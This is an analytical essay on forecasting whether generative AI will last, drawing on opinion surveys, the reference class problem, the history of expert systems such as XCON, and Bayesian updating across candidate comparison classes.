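Americans' feelings about AI hardly changed in the year to June 2026, even though surveys showed steady growth in its use. That month, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. A year earlier, the figures were 50%, 10% and 38%.

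Many people who worry about AI must also have used it. In YouGov's February 2026 survey, 63% of Americans had used AI at some point. If 52% are more concerned than excited about it, the two groups add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults belong to both. The true overlap is presumably much larger, because this minimum assumes that everyone who has never used AI is worried about it. The two figures come from different surveys, but small differences between them would not remove the overlap.

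People often worry about AI's effects on society. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports an October survey of more than 7,300 adults in which AI scored 42 out of 100, where below 50 means opinion is more negative than positive. Respondents expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared job losses and 56% feared that people would come to depend on AI for thinking. Almost half ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI.

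The same person can find AI useful and worry about its effects. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, based on interviews with Claude users, an Israeli lawyer describes saving time by having AI review contracts but worrying about losing the ability to read them unaided. The interviews cover only people who chose to use Claude and to talk about it, so they are not evidence of how common this is, but this lawyer's opinion of AI would be a poor guide to how much they use it.

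Experts and the public disagree most about AI's benefits. In an earlier Pew comparison, 69% of AI experts and 21% of US adults thought AI would help the economy, according to eMarketer. But similar shares, 55% of the experts and 59% of the public, had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Self-interest probably doesn't explain the experts' low confidence, because many of them presumably work for such companies or hope to.

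Public dislike is a weak sign that people will stop using AI, but even voters who use a chatbot every day may support laws that limit what employers, schools or hospitals can do with it. The British law that followed the crash of 1882 similarly held back electric lighting.

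## Choosing past technologies to compare with generative AI

A forecaster's starting estimate of whether generative AI will last depends on which past technologies they compare it with. Surveys, trials and expert forecasts can only adjust that estimate. Before looking at any evidence about AI itself, a forecaster who compares it with electricity will be more confident that it will last than one who compares it with NFTs.

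*The reference class problem is your problem too*, by the philosopher Alan Hájek, describes how an event's probability can change with the way the event is classified. Generative AI can accurately be classified as a heavily promoted technology, a kind of consumer software or the latest of several AI booms, but the technologies in these groups have lasted at different rates. Hájek argues that the problem affects people who treat probability as a personal degree of belief as well as those who define it as a frequency in past cases, so a forecaster cannot avoid it by calling the starting estimate a judgement.

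Choosing a comparison group is easier when there are many cases to predict. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can limit the damage when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot determine the right probability for a single case. A bank with a million borrowers can check which ways of grouping them gave accurate forecasts, but this isn't possible for generative AI because it is a single case.

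### The case for using past cases anyway

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, makes a well-known case for comparison with similar past cases. Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Then one of them, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. He had not thought of this when he made his own estimate. The team took eight years to finish.

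Kahneman and Lovallo distinguish the "inside view", a forecast based on the details of a project, from the "outside view", a forecast based on the record of similar projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure. A planner chooses a class of past projects, works out how their results varied, and decides where the new project is likely to fall in that range. In Flyvbjerg's records, rail projects cost an average of about 45% more than planned, so a planner who knew nothing else could add about that much to a new estimate.

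The procedure works best with many past cases that closely resemble the new one, but generative AI has few precedents, none of them close. Wang and Chen call comparisons with earlier booms "useful but dangerous" because AI differs from railways, dot-com companies and crypto in its supply chain, how it makes money and how institutions use it.

### Five candidate classes

General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, are the most favorable comparison. Generative AI resembles them because people in most occupations use it, it keeps improving, and programmers build new products with it. But it is easier to start using, since a chatbot doesn't require rewiring a factory. A forecaster who chose this class would consider lasting use almost certain and expect large productivity gains to take decades.

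Economists can be sure a technology is general-purpose only after it has spread, so the class of general-purpose technologies contains only successes. Its success rate is 100%, whatever the chances looked like at the start. A fair version would also include technologies that people expected to spread everywhere but that did not.

Chatbots also resemble consumer software such as search engines and social networks. People can try them in seconds, often for free, and stop using them just as easily. But each additional user costs more to serve, and a chatbot does not become much more useful when someone's friends join, as a social network does. This comparison suggests that people will keep using chatbots if retention holds up, though the leading products may change often. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of consumer software before the outcomes were known. A fair list would have to include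 the crypto trading apps and perhaps the online courses.

By The Economist's rough count, hyped technologies have a 30–50% chance of wide use after a slump. Generative AI has attracted similar press attention, large investments and ambitious promises. However, many technologies on Gartner's charts had hardly any users when excitement peaked, whereas ChatGPT alone has more than a billion a week. The success rate is probably higher among hyped technologies that already had many users, but The Economist's count does not separate them.

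Crypto and NFTs are the most pessimistic comparison. They attracted some of the same kinds of investors and promoters as generative AI, and their user numbers also rose quickly. The main difference is that their users often hoped to resell what they bought. A forecaster who ignored this difference would expect most generative AI users to leave, as speculators do when prices fall.

*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) uses one mathematical model for both NFTs and AI. The model links supply, demand and investment, and lets growth in one technology create room for growth in related ones. If investment or the spread of growth between technologies is too strong, the model produces irregular booms and busts. The paper says the model reproduces the pattern of NFT trading and warns that AI could suffer another "winter", a period when funding and interest dry up.

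The model shows how a winter could happen but not how likely one is. Its NFT data end in April 2021, before the market's largest boom and the crash that followed. Its demand equation also assumes that demand recovers after people have bought what they want. That assumption suits food and perhaps games consoles, but it makes the model a poor guide to whether people will give up a technology for good.

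Earlier AI booms look like the closest match because they involved the same field and similar promises. In *Broken Promises*, Garvy (2018) describes two booms between 1956 and 1996 and says that busts have always followed. *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) disputes the usual account of the first bust, arguing that AI research grew steadily through the 1970s and that the real winter began in the late 1980s. There may therefore be two past AI busts to compare with, or only one.

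The rule of succession is a simple formula for estimating a chance from so few cases:

estimated chance = (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case will succeed, assuming that every success rate was equally likely before the first case. The chance is 25% after no successes in two cases and 33% after none in one. But a technology can stay in use after a bust, as the internet did, so a forecaster needs to know what became of the technology after each boom.

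### Expert systems and XCON

An expert system is a program that applies "if this, then that" rules taken from human specialists. Engineers interviewed the specialists, wrote the rules, and tested the program on real cases. Expert systems were the main commercial form of AI in the 1980s. They are the strongest challenge to the view that good early evidence is enough to identify a lasting technology, because the best-known one worked.

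Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, let customers choose from many components. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Digital employee Polit, explains that some orders contained parts that would not work together and others lacked essential parts. Technical editors checked every order, which caused a bottleneck, and many attempts to automate the work had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built an expert system that could do it. Digital received the program in 1980 with about 750 rules and named it XCON. Within a few years, it had 2,500 rules and handled every order for VAX-11 computers made in the United States.

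Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from the late 1980s, reports that XCON saved Digital $25 million a year. According to Communications of the ACM, Digital itself claimed savings of more than $40 million from XCON and a related system. Digital sold computers to AI researchers, so it had an interest in the technology's reputation. But it used XCON for real work every day and had no obvious reason to keep running it at a loss.

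XCON was expensive to maintain. Digital's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from the university, before they could maintain it themselves. The company later trained new staff with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1989, 59 technical staff maintained its expert systems. If each cost $150,000 a year (an invented figure), the total would be about $9 million, which is easy to justify with savings of $40 million. For a firm that expected to save $1 million, even seven such staff would have cost more than the savings.

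Time notes that for several years XCON was the only commercial expert system by which other companies could judge the technology. Many evidently judged it favorably. IBM had 50 systems running and expected the number to double every year for the next few years. The chemical company Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. Governments invested too, after Japan announced an ambitious plan for intelligent computers.

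### The collapse of the specialised computers

Most expert systems were written in Lisp, a language popular with AI researchers that ordinary computers of the time ran slowly. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) describes two companies that came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to sell computers designed to run Lisp. In 1986, Symbolics had 58% of the market and Lisp Machines Inc. had 13%.

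Sales grew fast just before the collapse. Phillips puts the market at $85 million in 1985 and $200 million in 1986, though the two estimates come from different trade reports. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. By then, nearly everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one, and the price of a Symbolics machine had fallen from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun were improving quickly and cost about half as much. Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993.

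Expert systems could run on ordinary computers, so the collapse of the hardware market did not by itself show that they were useless. But when Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, telephoned the owners of commercial systems from a catalogue compiled in 1987, most of the systems had fallen into disuse or been abandoned by 1992, while about a third were still thriving. The market for expert systems reached roughly a tenth of the $4 billion that forecasters had expected.

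Gill found that companies generally stopped using the systems for reasons other than technical or economic failure. Users did not accept them, their developers left, companies struggled to move from development to maintenance, or managers' priorities changed.

### What survived

The rule-based method survived inside other products. Senator reports that Oracle and other database makers added rule processing as a feature. Trilogy built a general version of what XCON did so that sales teams elsewhere could configure complicated orders, and the company employed more than 800 people by 1999. i2 Technologies, founded by a former employee of Texas Instruments' AI laboratory, sold software for planning factory production and deliveries. Its 1998 revenue was $362 million, well above the size of the Lisp machine market in 1986.

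These companies seldom called their products expert systems. People in the industry told Phillips that once a program succeeded, they stopped calling it AI. A search for expert systems by name in the 1990s would therefore have undercounted them. But a low count would still have been partly right, because *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organizations, found that they used the available technology very little, and often in routine roles.

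Expert systems fell far short of their promoters' promises, so they count as a disappointment by the standard applied to the Segway. A more generous forecaster could count the rule-based software of the 1990s as a success. With two past AI booms, that change would raise the estimate from the rule of succession from 25% to 50%.

Senator regards expert systems as a boom that ended in disillusionment. But Senator thinks the current boom could deflate slowly, as people learn what the technology is good for, or turn out to be justified, as the internet boom was.

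### What early evidence would have shown

In 1987, expert systems appeared to be succeeding. Large companies were building more of them, the best-known example was saving millions, and sales of specialised computers had just more than doubled. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published accounts of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours, minutes or seconds. But companies are more likely to write about a system that works than about one they have dropped.

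*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at a 1984 conference where AI researchers discussed a "deep unease" about high expectations. One speaker, Drew McDermott, described a worst case in which government projects collapsed, start-ups failed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the word AI. He called it unlikely, but much of it happened within about five years. The warning came early enough to be useful, unlike the crypto letter of 2022.

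By January 1990 the figures for expert systems were mixed. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (Cutter Information Corp., 1990), a newsletter issue for expert system managers and developers, estimated how many copies of the software for building these systems had been sold in the US.

| Type of software | Sold in 1988 | Forecast for 1989 | Sold in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For workstations and powerful personal computers | 3,500 | 7,000 | 4,500 |
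| For mainframes, the largest business computers | 175 | 400 | 237 |

Sales grew by about 30%, which would be healthy in most industries, but the newsletter had forecast that they would at least double. Several suppliers had gone out of business, and many that used to answer the newsletter's questions promptly had become reluctant to share their figures. The newsletter still said the market was in its best shape for three years and that 1991 and 1992 would be even better. It said that anyone really interested could already see that the technology was "here to stay".

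Evidence of retention was missing, and counts of systems built, like counts of sign-ups, could not show whether people kept using a system. Someone could have telephoned the owners of the systems in the 1987 catalogue two years later, instead of waiting until the 1990s, and would probably have found many of the systems already unused.

Generative AI looks better than expert systems on this point. Most paying ChatGPT customers stay for at least several months, and people can use a chatbot without hiring a specialist to write its rules. The comparison is more worrying for custom AI tools that companies build for themselves. Those tools also need people to maintain them, connect them to older software and persuade colleagues to use them, and they could also be abandoned when their builders leave. Senator adds that expert systems often helped with only a small part of a job. Even a perfect diagnosis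 program would not save doctors much time, because they spend little of their working day on diagnosis.

Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, had a similar start to expert systems. According to Communications of the ACM, both began as bold and disputed ideas, came out of university and company laboratories, and reached the market through start-ups at about the same time. Relational databases became standard in businesses, but expert systems did not, mainly because most companies could not build up the skills to use them. In the mid-1980s, the number of scarce specialists a customer needed might therefore have been a better sign of whether a technology would last than the amount the best customer saved.

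### How much the starting point matters

Forecasters can update a forecast by multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Suppose the early evidence about generative AI has a combined likelihood ratio of 5. This figure and the starting chances below are illustrative.

| Starting chance of lasting | A comparison that might suggest it | Starting odds | Odds after the evidence | Chance after the evidence |
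|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Crypto and NFTs | 0.11 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 30% | Earlier AI booms, or a cautious count of hyped technologies | 0.43 | 2.14 | 68% |
| 60% | Consumer software with many regular users | 1.50 | 7.50 | 88% |

In this example, the choice of comparison affects the result more than all the evidence does. Three people can agree about every piece of evidence and still end up at 36%, 68% and 88%. The optimist's odds are 13.5 times the sceptic's both before and after they consider the evidence. The sceptic would need evidence with a combined ratio of 67.5 to reach 88%.

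A forecaster who is unsure which class to use can take a weighted average of the classes' estimates. Weighting the 10% estimate at 20%, the 30% estimate at 50% and the 60% estimate at 30% gives a starting chance of 35%, which the same evidence raises to 73%. The weights are still a matter of judgement, but writing them down lets other people see where they disagree.

### Counting the same evidence twice

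The combined ratio of 5 is easy to inflate by treating overlapping signals as independent. Suppose two signals, such as a large number of weekly users and high subscription revenue, each have a ratio of 3. If they are independent among both lasting and failed technologies, their combined ratio is 9, which raises a 30% starting chance of lasting to 79%. If both reflect the same people using the same product, the combined ratio is close to 3, and the chance rises only to 56%.

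Most real signals partly overlap, so the ratio for the second signal should come from comparing only technologies that already show the first. Suppose that, among technologies with many weekly users, 90% of those that last and 80% of those that fail also have high revenue. High revenue then adds a ratio of only 90 ÷ 80, or about 1.13, and the two signals together have a ratio of about 3.4. The chance that the technology lasts rises to 59%.

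A less obvious kind of double counting happens when a forecaster uses the same evidence to choose the class and to adjust the starting chance. If a forecaster compares generative AI with successful consumer software because generative AI's users keep coming back, the starting chance already includes good retention, and multiplying by a ratio for good retention counts it again. A forecaster also double counts by ruling out the comparison with NFTs because people do not buy AI to resell it, then treating the lack of resale as a further good sign.

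### Few cases, known outcomes and a changing product

The earlier comparison of retention included only two lasting technologies and three others. If both lasting technologies and one of the others showed a certain signal, the likelihood ratio would be 3. If two of the others showed it, the ratio would be 1.5, and if none did, it would be infinite. With so few cases, a disagreement about a single technology can change the result more than any new survey of AI users.

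Forecasters also know how the past cases turned out, so they can easily find a feature that separates the successes from the failures among five technologies, but it may be a coincidence. Gill avoided part of this problem by starting from a catalogue compiled before the outcomes were known. People forecasting AI could similarly publish their comparison class and signals before applying the signals to technologies they had not examined.

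Generative AI is also changing so quickly that last year's evidence may be about a different tool. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months. XCON improved too, but only as fast as people could write and correct its rules. Rapid improvement weakens negative evidence more than positive evidence, since a tool that was already useful should remain so unless its price rises or a new version is worse. But forecasters who dismiss every bad result because a better model has since come out could not discover that they were wrong.

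### Whether AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, both of which transformed economies. They consider AI important, but they see it as a tool people can control and expect its effects will probably take decades. They distinguish between improving AI models, building useful products with them, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. The last is slow, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, and a better model does not automatically speed it up.

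The shallow use of AI at work and the small productivity gains so far fit this view. The very rapid growth in chatbot users seems to contradict it, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that user counts exaggerate adoption when many people use AI only a little.

Critics reply that no past technology is a good guide, because AI can help improve itself. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI takes over AI research and progress then accelerates dramatically. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic gives this argument some support. Roman and Bertolotti also list "rapid and recursive advancement" among the reasons older models of how technologies spread do not fit AI. But engineers have long used computers to design better computers, so AI may differ only in degree.

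Rejecting every comparison would leave forecasters with only the inside view, which misled Kahneman's team. It seems better to use different comparisons for different questions. Factory electrification is a reasonable guide to how long firms take to reorganize. Consumer software is a reasonable guide to whether people keep using a chatbot, and expert systems to whether a company's custom tool will stay in use after the people who built it leave. None of these helps much in predicting what happens if AI takes over most AI research.

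Both sides expect people to go on using AI, so their dispute matters much less to the question of lasting use than it does to investors. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organizations will take decades to adapt, most of the revenue will arrive too late to pay for today's chips.
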